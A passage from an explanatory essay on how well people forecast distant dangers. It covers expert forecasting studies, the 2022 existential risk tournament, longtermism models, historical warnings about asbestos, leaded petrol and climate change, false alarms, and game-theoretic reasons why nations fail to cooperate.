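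The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, but left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the task too easy. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both years, so the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 questions about the next 25 years, or 12 percent. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases, or 23 percent.

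When events are this rare, 0.25 is too easy a standard. A forecaster who gives every country a zero chance scores 0.12 on the 25-year nuclear questions, because 12 percent of the events happened. A tougher baseline is to give every country the true frequency of 12 percent, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Average Brier score | Always zero | Always the true frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
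|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, all periods | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Borders, all periods | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

Experts and non-experts both beat the two baselines over 25 years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such forecasting is impossible. Experts gave the countries that tested a nuclear weapon within 25 years an average 72 percent chance of doing so, and gave the rest 9 percent. Non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

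One expert's reasoning survives from 1997. The expert thought that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces held them back, with exceptions in South Asia and North Korea. India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers, and the expert expected national feeling there to outweigh sanctions. The expert put North Korea five to ten years away, and it carried out a test nine years later.

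The samples are very small, and the nuclear results rest on only three countries. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three published commentaries, calculates what would have happened if a government had acted whenever an expert put the five-year risk at 30 percent or more. The government would have caught 82 percent of the real cases, with false alarms in only 4 percent of the others. But Pakistan was the only country that tested within five years of either survey, and eleven experts had judged it in 1997. The 82 percent therefore means that nine of those eleven experts were right about Pakistan. The 4 percent represents about eleven false alarms in 281 forecasts, so fewer than half of all the alarms would have been true.

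Sceptics can also object that the questions were easy and the period calm, and Tetlock and colleagues accept this. They extend their curves beyond 25 years and estimate that border forecasts would be no better than a constant 50 percent after about 50 years, while the nuclear experts would still beat that standard after a century. The second estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates from 25 years of data to a hundred, and because the lazy forecaster also beats a constant 50 percent.

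The commentaries mostly discuss why expertise helped with forecasts about bombs but not about borders. Daniel Treisman, whose view Tetlock and colleagues report, thinks experts have an advantage only when causes are moderately regular, because everybody can predict the outcome when causes are very regular and nobody can when they are very irregular. Building a bomb takes certain materials, skills and a political decision, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest testing this explanation by giving non-experts a checklist, which ought to help them more with bombs than with borders.

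Etel Solingen proposed that non-experts overrated the danger because they assumed that any threatened state able to build a bomb would eventually do so. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 25 or more nuclear powers, and by 2023 there were nine. The average forecasts for individual countries partly support Solingen's explanation. Non-experts gave Japan and South Korea each a 10 percent chance of getting the bomb within 25 years, twice the experts' figure, and gave Saudi Arabia 14 percent, compared with the experts' 6. On Iran, however, the experts were further from the outcome, at 52 percent compared with the non-experts' 46.

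Poast objects to asking for a bare probability, because a good theory predicts what will happen *if* something else does. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer forecast that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. Poast counts the forecast as quite accurate, which seems generous, since NATO expanded instead and the forecast was never tested. But Poast is right that decision-makers need conditional forecasts, because to avoid a catastrophe they have to know how its probability would change if they acted.

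### How small risks add up

Forecasters who look decades ahead have to turn a risk per year into a risk over the whole period. If an event has probability *f* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such event in *T* years is:

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4 percent. Adding the hundred yearly risks gives 100 percent, which is too high because it counts centuries with two or more events more than once. People more often make the opposite mistake and give a long period much the same risk as a short one. A 10 percent risk over five years, for example, should become 19 percent over ten years and 41 percent over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who started at 10 percent or more didn't raise their estimates enough for longer periods.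 The proliferation experts came closest to the formula.

A long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the yearly risk is tiny, and nobody can rerun history to check whether the risk was low or the world was lucky. If the chance of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 had been 5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for all 25 years would still have been 28 percent (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28).

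For the same reason, forecasters who dismiss a rare disaster score well until it happens. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, compared with 13 percent among the other forecasters, and the experts scored better because no war occurred. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war in that period would have reversed the ranking, with Brier scores of 0.85 for the experts and 0.73 for the rest (lower is better).

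The Brier score also barely distinguishes bad errors from terrible ones. Suppose a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a chance of 1 in 100 and another gave it 1 in 10,000. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost 1.00. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such cases, which is −ln(*f*) when an event given probability *f* happens. The two forecasters then score 4.6 and 9.2, so the second gets twice the penalty for a probability a hundred times lower.

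### The 2022 tournament

A more recent test involved far more people, though over a much shorter time. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how they did on the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025.

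Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions in the table were about standard tests of language models. The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI reached that level in July 2025.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
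|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters do not always underestimate technology, as the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

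Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

This result should be interpreted cautiously because many of the questions were about slow changes or unlikely events, which simple rules predict well. A rule that assumes no change will score well every year until a catastrophic transition and then miss the transition, so a good average score does not make it useful for warning people.

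The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about risks by 2100 were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed on the long-term risks, others would have had some reason to follow them. More questions can be scored in 2030, which will show whether accuracy over eight years is a better guide to whose warnings to trust.

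One of the 2030 questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that there is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. Both groups' similarly low forecasts for the Olympiad medal proved too low, so these could too.

### How influence fades

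Foreseeing a distant danger is useful only if people can do something lasting about it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2019) examines this problem as an objection to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He points out that some distant facts are easy to predict but impossible to change, such as the rough number of stars a billion years from now. Others are easy to predict and change but unimportant, such as where the light from a laser pointer aimed at the sky will be in a billion years.

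Tarsney's model starts from an action that slightly raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists 1,000 years from now. The difference lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant. For example, a war might destroy the civilisation anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve. If such events happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the probability that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). At one event per thousand years (*r* = 0.001), 37 percent of the original difference is left after 1,000 years, 5 percent after 3,000 and almost nothing after 10,000.

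The expected value of the action is then a sum over all future years:

Expected value = *p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*

Here *v*(*t*) is how much better year *t* is with a civilisation than without one. If *v* stays constant over a very long future, the formula simplifies to *pv* ÷ *r*.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million: public health programmes in poor countries, which would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, and research to prevent pandemics. To find a cautious value for *p*, the amount by which the research would raise humanity's chance of survival, he supposes that all of humanity working on survival for the next thousand years would raise that chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, according to the notes to the 2023 version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*.

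According to Thornley's plain-language *Summary*, if humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, the pandemic research is the better choice only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, or one event in 83 million years. If *v* is six billion healthy years of life per year, then *pv* is 0.00012, and dividing it by 10,000 gives this threshold. If people eventually settle other stars, *v* grows roughly with the cube of time, and the *Summary* puts the threshold at 0.000135, or one event in about 7,400 years.

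These thresholds are very sensitive to the inputs. Suppose the money lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and the future civilisation on Earth holds a hundred times as much value as today's. The limit for *r* in the Earth-bound case then rises to 0.006, or one event in about 170 years. Changing two guesses has moved it by a factor of 500,000. Even so, the bleakest academic estimate that Tarsney knows of would exceed the new limit. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity a 50 percent chance of not surviving the next century, which corresponds to 0.69 percent a year. (Rees was writing about the present century, and the model only begins in a thousand years, when the risk may be quite different.)

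Tarsney concludes that unpredictability is a serious but not fatal problem for longtermism, at least for people willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous gains. The model is less useful for judging real forecasts because the value of *r* is a guess. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, so nobody has measured how fast predictability declines over that span.

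### Which parts of a transition people have predicted

People have done best at predicting the direction of change, at least while a trend lasts. That is why the trend rule was so hard to beat in the 2022 tournament. But the rule doesn't warn of turning points, and neither do many futurists. Luu writes that Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, tended to declare a trend important and likely to continue just before it stopped.

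Forecasters who understood the science or engineering behind a change have also predicted how it would come about. The proliferation experts did this, as did the physicist Leo Szilard when he foresaw the atomic bomb. Such forecasts are possible only once that knowledge exists. Tarsney writes that nobody living 200 years ago could have imagined the dangers that most worry people today, including nuclear war and engineered diseases.

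Forecasts of dates have been much less reliable. The expert who put North Korea's bomb five to ten years away was right. But Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983, which was too early, and most participants in the 2022 tournament expected the mathematics gold medal later than it came. Because the errors go in both directions, no simple correction, such as adding ten years to every forecast, would fix them.

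There is least evidence on whether people can predict how large a harm will be. None of the studies described here tested whether anyone could predict how many people a new technology would harm. Even for an ordinary quantity in carbon capture, forecasts made only two years ahead were too high by factors of 32 and 60. The Hand formula multiplies the probability of a loss by its size, so a forecaster who is right about a danger may still be unable to say how much it is worth spending to avoid it.

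## Why correct warnings are often ignored

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that dust from asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre, was harming the workers who processed it. Her warning required no long-range forecast, because the harm was already happening. The Chief Inspector published her findings in an annual report that circulated widely among politicians. Nobody acted on the findings, although nobody had refuted them, and Britain did not ban asbestos until a century later.

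The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 histories of this kind, from overfishing to mad cow disease. A second volume (2013) adds more, along with a study of false alarms. The editors mostly chose cases in which they thought the warning had been right, so the two volumes can show how correct warnings fail but can't be used to estimate how common they are among all warnings.

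The second volume includes *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee. From the 1920s, oil companies added a lead compound to petrol to prevent engine "knocking", when fuel ignites too early. American sales of leaded petrol had ended by 1986 and European countries had banned it by 2000, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*.

| | Asbestos | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1898 (Britain) | 1922 (United States) |
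| First binding national limits | 1931 (Britain) | 1973 (United States), upheld in court in 1976 |
| End of use | 1999 in Britain | 1986 in the United States |
| Delay from warning to end of use | 101 years | 64 years |
| Estimated harm | 400,000 cancer deaths expected in Europe in the decades after 2001 | About 200,000 tonnes of lead a year from American cars at the peak; an average loss of 5 IQ points in a study of exposed children |

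The delay before the first limits was shorter, at 33 years for asbestos and 51 for petrol. But the British asbestos rules of 1931 covered only parts of the manufacturing process and did nothing for the people who installed asbestos, who were often at greater risk. By 1968, the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under the rules.

### Evidence that is always out of date

A year after Deane's report, a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man with lung disease from asbestos dust. The man said ten people had been working in his room when he started, and he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to control dust, so the disease should become rarer. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked whether the man's workmates had really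 died.

People repeated Murray's reassurance for decades because asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure begins. Doctors could not measure the harm done by the dust of 1910 until about 1935. By then the factories were cleaner, so managers could say that the figures described conditions that no longer existed. Testing that claim would take another 25 years, and by then the factories would be cleaner still. The European Environment Agency calls this gap the "latency lacuna".

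Visitors to asbestos factories also tended to meet survivors, which made the work look safer than it was. In the 1980s, workers reassured a union safety adviser by pointing out pensioners who had spent 20 or 30 years in the plant and still came to its annual party. Deane had described the mistake of judging the danger by the survivors in 1898, and had asked for statistics on deaths.

British officials finally surveyed asbestos workers in a study published in 1930. Of the 363 people examined, a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Among those with at least 20 years in the job, 66 percent had it. These figures were probably too low, because the survey left out everyone who had already quit through illness.

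### Who has to prove what

In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from petrol would probably hang in the air over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors, which was developing the lead additive, whether anyone had considered public health. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, replied that the company had given the matter serious thought, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

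In October 1924 the lead additive used in petrol killed five workers from one New Jersey plant within about a week, and newspapers printed pictures of others in straitjackets. The Surgeon General called a conference for the following May. At the conference, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. He and his allies wanted the industry to show that the fuel was safe. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, wanted the doctors to prove harm first. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some laboratory animals had died.

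The conference ended after less than seven hours, and Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and studied 252 people, including chauffeurs and garage attendants. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still reveal damage. It urged the government to keep studying the question, but the Public Health Service never did.

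A study of 252 exposed people can easily miss a real danger. Suppose an illness normally strikes 1 person in 100, and a chemical doubles the rate. You would expect about five cases in the study instead of two or three, but chance alone can produce five. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5 percent, a scientist would need to see at least six cases. Six or more would appear only 39 percent of the time, so the study would usually miss the danger, and it would do so even more often if the illness took decades to appear.

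A demanding standard of proof can be reasonable. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, privately shared some of the doctors' worries but wrote that their argument would apply equally to "the thousand and one other poisons" of modern life. A country that banned everything suspected of causing harm would give up a great deal. How much evidence it should demand before banning something depends on what it would have to give up, which is the burden of precautions in the Hand formula.

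With petrol, the burden may have been small. Blending in alcohol also stops knocking, and in 1921 Midgley drove a car to an engineers' meeting on a 30 percent alcohol blend and praised its advantages, though he said that making enough alcohol from farm waste would have cost two dollars a gallon at the time. But by 1925 his company was telling the public that no alternative existed, and the conference barely discussed the question.

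### Who controlled the research

For the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive. Their main scientist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled it with others in the same plant who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and could not be very harmful. When critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead in them too, and took this as confirmation.

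In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, showed that this argument was wrong because the lead levels in Kehoe's farmers were typical for the twentieth century but not natural. His measurements of ice cores and ancient mummies implied that people carried roughly 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Patterson then lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

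Public money for research on lead and children became available in the 1970s. Herbert Needleman measured the lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and linked higher levels to an average loss of about 5 IQ points. The industry called this loss small and later attacked his character. Needleman is also an author of the history told here, so he was not a neutral witness. The loss may be small for one child, but its effect across a population is larger. If IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering everyone's score by 5 points raises the share below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 percent and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3 to 1.0 percent.

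Asbestos firms also tried to control what people knew. In 1953 the manufacturer Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. He found that those with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but he published it in 1955. In Japan, doctors identified a severe nervous disease in 1956 among people who ate fish from Minamata Bay. The chemical company Chisso knew it was discharging methylmercury into the bay, and it hindered researchers who were looking for the cause of the disease. According to the European Environment Agency, the government put industrial growth first and did not accept the cause until 1968, the year Chisso stopped using the process that produced the methylmercury.

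Concealment explains only part of the delay. Doll's finding was in print by 1955, yet the British government took about 30 more years to compensate asbestos workers for lung cancer, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

Responsibility was split among federal agencies, which made it easier for firms to find an official ally. While the Surgeon General was worrying about leaded petrol, the Bureau of Mines was testing it with General Motors' money. The Bureau agreed to let Ethyl approve its reports before publication and to avoid the word "lead", even in internal letters. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, whose job is to prevent unfair competition, ordered rival fuel sellers to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe". The next year the Justice Department sued Ethyl for restraining competition. None of these bodies was responsible for deciding whether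 the fuel was safe and enforcing that decision.

### Costs today, benefits in forty years

A firm that stops using asbestos bears a measurable cost immediately, while the people it saves would have fallen ill decades later and can't be identified. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, appears on average about 40 years after exposure. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a death that costs society €1 million in 40 years counts as only €142,000 today. The asbestos company Turner Brothers, whose profits peaked at nearly £9 million in 1965, paid even less than that, giving the widows of workers with asbestosis £1 a week.

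Dutch officials expected 52,600 asbestos victims in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. They estimated that a ban in 1965, soon after most experts had accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, would have prevented about 34,000 of those cases. The Netherlands did not ban asbestos until 1993. The case for an earlier ban is clearer in hindsight, but the evidence was already public in 1965, and some American oil refineries had been using mineral wool instead of asbestos since the 1940s.

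Leaded petrol lost its strongest defender when General Motors' financial interests changed. The company sold Ethyl, which made the lead additive, in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit catalytic converters to its cars to meet new pollution limits. Lead ruins the platinum in these converters, so General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, now wanted it gone. Regulators still had to win a court case to limit lead on health grounds, but the car and oil industries no longer opposed them together. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol halved and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37 percent.

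### Early warnings about the climate

A lack of data does not explain the slow response to global warming. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is now 3°C, so he was right about the mechanism and within a factor of about two on the size. But he did not mean his prediction as a warning. He was trying to explain the ice ages, he expected coal-burning to take many centuries to have such an effect, and he looked forward to the milder weather.

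By the late 1970s scientists at the oil company Exxon were making much better predictions. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared them with later temperatures in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections recorded from 1977 to 2003 were accurate, depending on the test. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, close to what happened. Their average score was 72 percent, where 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no change. The forecasts that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

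In public the company emphasised doubt, and in 2000 it ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone, and its scientists did publish much of their work in journals. Because that work was available and governments also had evidence from other sources, honesty from Exxon would probably not have been enough to prevent the rise in emissions. President Johnson's science advisers had described the danger in 1965, and in 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming. Yet by the early 2020s the world's annual emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 percent above their 1990 level.

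### How many alarms are false?

Critics of precaution argue that governments should not act on every warning, because many warnings are wrong and acting on them is expensive. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of the agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner tested this argument on 88 cases that had been called regulatory false alarms. They accepted the label only if a government had imposed measures against a suspected danger and later research had shown, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the danger did not exist.

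| Classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain ("the jury is still out") | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 |
| Real false alarm | 4 |

One of the four false alarms was the swine flu of 1976. Twelve soldiers at an American army base caught a new strain that resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. No pandemic followed, but 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time doctors noticed that it seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in about 1 in 100,000 to 200,000 recipients.

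Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was an overreaction, and the figures support their view. The programme was to cost $135 million, while earlier flu pandemics had cost the country $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. If vaccination could have prevented the whole loss, it was worth its cost when the chance of a pandemic was above 1.9 percent, based on the 1957 loss, or 3.5 percent, based on the 1968 loss. If it could have prevented only half the loss, those thresholds double. The officials' clearer mistake was that they never openly discussed making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared.

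The other three cases were less dramatic. American regulators required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that turned out to cause bladder cancer in rats but not in people. They delayed the use of irradiation to kill germs in food. They also had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease, which then did much less damage than it had the year before.

Hansen and Tickner count four false alarms in 88 cases, under 5 percent, and conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count cannot support so broad a claim, because the share would rise to 41 percent if all 32 uncertain dangers turned out not to exist. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that an earlier version of the study counted dangers as real on weak grounds, such as the lack of a known safe dose. The published list does contain doubtful entries, such as monosodium glutamate, a flavouring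 that it classes as a real risk but that American regulators regard as generally safe.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem than the labels. All 88 were on the list because a critic had called them false alarms, so the study tests the critics more than the people who gave the warnings, and shows that critics often speak too soon. Requiring government action also excludes most bad predictions, since regulators usually want some evidence before they act. The invented example in the section on hindsight had 114 warnings, 98 of them false. If regulators had acted on 12 of the true ones and 3 of the false ones, a study of regulated dangers would have found that 20 percent of the warnings were false, compared with 86 percent of all the warnings given.

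### Disasters that never came

*The Population Bomb*, a 1968 bestseller by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. This prediction would not have qualified for the list, because famines in that decade, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere, killed millions of people at most. The world's population has since more than doubled, and food production has grown faster.

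Ehrlich's forecast was wrong, even if some of the effort to grow more food was a response to fears like his. Some of his defenders say that his warning helped to prevent the disaster, but he had written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs". Work on the new varieties of wheat and rice that raised harvests enormously had also begun long before his warning. Plant breeders had been developing them since the 1940s, and Indian and Pakistani farmers were already planting the new wheat when the book came out.

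Believing such forecasts could also do harm. Ehrlich expressed a fear of overpopulation that many officials already shared, and during India's state of emergency in 1975–77 the government sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure. Hansen and Tickner describe the harm from false alarms as mainly economic, which may be true of saccharin labels but is not true of every failed prediction of disaster.

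Nobody has a complete list of such predictions, so nobody knows what share of them come true. Judging by the known cases, which were not chosen at random, warnings about a specific harm that can be checked probably deserve more trust than projections of trends. Deane and Clark described a specific substance that was reaching specific people, and somebody could have checked their claims by examining the workers. Ehrlich projected trends in population and food, and assumed that farmers would not adapt.

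### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would have read the date as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion finding and fixing such code, according to the consulting firm Gartner. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people decided that the problem had been a hoax.

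The Y2K fault was real, and it caused failures in programs that nobody had fixed properly. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. A ground station that processed images from American spy satellites also failed. Programmers had found many more such faults in tests before the deadline, which is the best evidence that the repairs prevented failures.

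It is hard to say whether the year-2000 repairs prevented a catastrophe. Italy, Russia and many small firms started late and spent little, yet they had few serious problems. They may have benefited from software that others had already repaired, and they depended less on computers. But their experience also suggests that some of the money spent on repairs elsewhere achieved very little. The year-2000 problem was probably a real danger that people exaggerated.

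Officials who prevent a disaster can rarely point to much evidence that they did so. If Britain had banned asbestos in 1900, no wave of cancers would have shown that the ban was needed, and manufacturers could have cited the ban for decades as a costly mistake.

### When an accident changes policy

After a visible accident, officials no longer have to prove that a danger exists. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists 12 events or kinds of event from other technologies and the policies that followed. The number of deaths does not predict the policy response.

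| Event | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | Too small to measure | No new American nuclear plants begun for decades |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Severe damage to wildlife | A 1990 law phasing in double hulls for tankers |
| Tuskegee study, made public in 1972 | Hundreds of men with untreated syphilis | A 1974 law on research involving people |
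| Cloning of Dolly the sheep, 1997 | None | Growing European opposition to genetically modified food |
| COVID-19, which may have come from a laboratory | Millions of deaths | No significant change in policy on risky virus research |

Agreement about the cause seems to matter more. Everyone knew which ship had spilled the oil in Alaska, and a double hull was an obvious remedy. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 confirmed a danger that chemists had already described, and the ozone treaty followed in 1987. But people still disagree about whether a laboratory was involved in COVID-19, so opponents of new limits on research can say there is nothing to correct.

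Dolly does not fit this pattern, because cloning a sheep has little to do with the safety of modified crops. Mad cow disease was equally irrelevant, but it had already shaken Europeans' trust in their food, and supermarkets could drop modified ingredients at little cost. Apparently, an accident that isn't good evidence can still lead to policy if the public is already uneasy and rejecting the technology costs little.

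The catalogue may also overstate how much accidents change policy. AI Impacts mostly lists events that people already connect with a policy change, and accidents that changed nothing are easy to leave out. Even Three Mile Island only reinforced an existing trend away from building nuclear plants. Hansen and Tickner point out that by late 1975, more than three years before the accident, American utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned nuclear projects and cancelled nine, mainly for financial reasons.

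An accident can even direct attention to the wrong danger. After the deaths of 1924, the makers of leaded petrol had to defend it in public. They blamed careless workers and argued that factory conditions had nothing to do with conditions in the street. The investigation that followed looked for illness in adults who worked with cars and fuel. But the main victims would be children, who breathed in small amounts of lead for years without any accident for newspapers to report.

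Slow harms like these seldom cause a single shocking event, but one person's story can sometimes have the same effect. In 1982 British television showed a documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who was dying of mesothelioma after working for a few months in an asbestos plant. Richard Doll, whose study had demonstrated the cancer risk 27 years earlier, criticised the film as emotional and unscientific. The government responded to the film by tightening the exposure limits and requiring licences for work with asbestos.

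## Why people who see a danger may still fail to cooperate

The British government could tighten its asbestos rules on its own, but it could not have stopped global warming or an arms race alone, because those depend on what other countries do. When a danger can be avoided only if several governments or firms hold back, each may believe in the danger and still go ahead because it expects the others to.

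### How belief changes the choice

Suppose two sides are deciding whether to race to build a dangerous technology or to hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, in arbitrary units. A side that holds back while the other races gets 0. The payoff a side expects from racing alone depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. If it doubts the danger, it expects to get ahead and get 4. If it believes in the danger, it expects the harm to cancel much of the gain, leaving it with 2.

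| Your choice | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, doubting the danger | 4 | 1 |
| Race, believing in the danger | 2 | 1 |

A side that doubts the danger does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side races. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

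For a side that believes in the danger, the best choice depends on what it expects. Write *p* for the probability that the other side holds back. The average payoffs are then:

Holding back: 3 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*

Racing: 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above one half. This is an assurance game, because each side prefers restraint if it is sure enough that the other will also hold back.

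In this game, believing in the danger makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both sides are already racing, neither wants to stop alone, because its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Each side also has to guess what the other believes. If one side thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other doubts the danger, it can put the chance of restraint at no more than 40 percent, so it should race. Two governments that are both convinced of the danger may still race because neither knows that the other is convinced.

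Cooperation is harder when a side doubts that the danger is real. Suppose it thinks the probability of real danger is *q*, so that its average payoff from racing alone is 4 − 2*q*, and the other payoffs stay the same. Holding back is then better only if *p*, the probability that the other side holds back, is above 1/(2*q*). If a side is 75 percent sure of the danger, it has to be more than 67 percent sure of the other's restraint. At 50 percent, it should race however much it trusts its rival.

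### Groups that knew the odds and lost

Economists and biologists have tested how people behave in such situations in games played for real money. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues had students play in groups of six. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game.

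| Chance of losing everything if the target is missed | Average earnings if everyone pays €20 | Average earnings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10 percent risk are easy to explain, because those groups earned more on average by taking the risk. At 90 percent risk, half the groups still failed, even though paying was worth five times as much as doing nothing and everybody knew it. Most players gave less than their share in the early rounds, and the groups that succeeded had to catch up at the end.

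The students could not discuss what to do, whereas governments talk constantly. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) therefore let players negotiate. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

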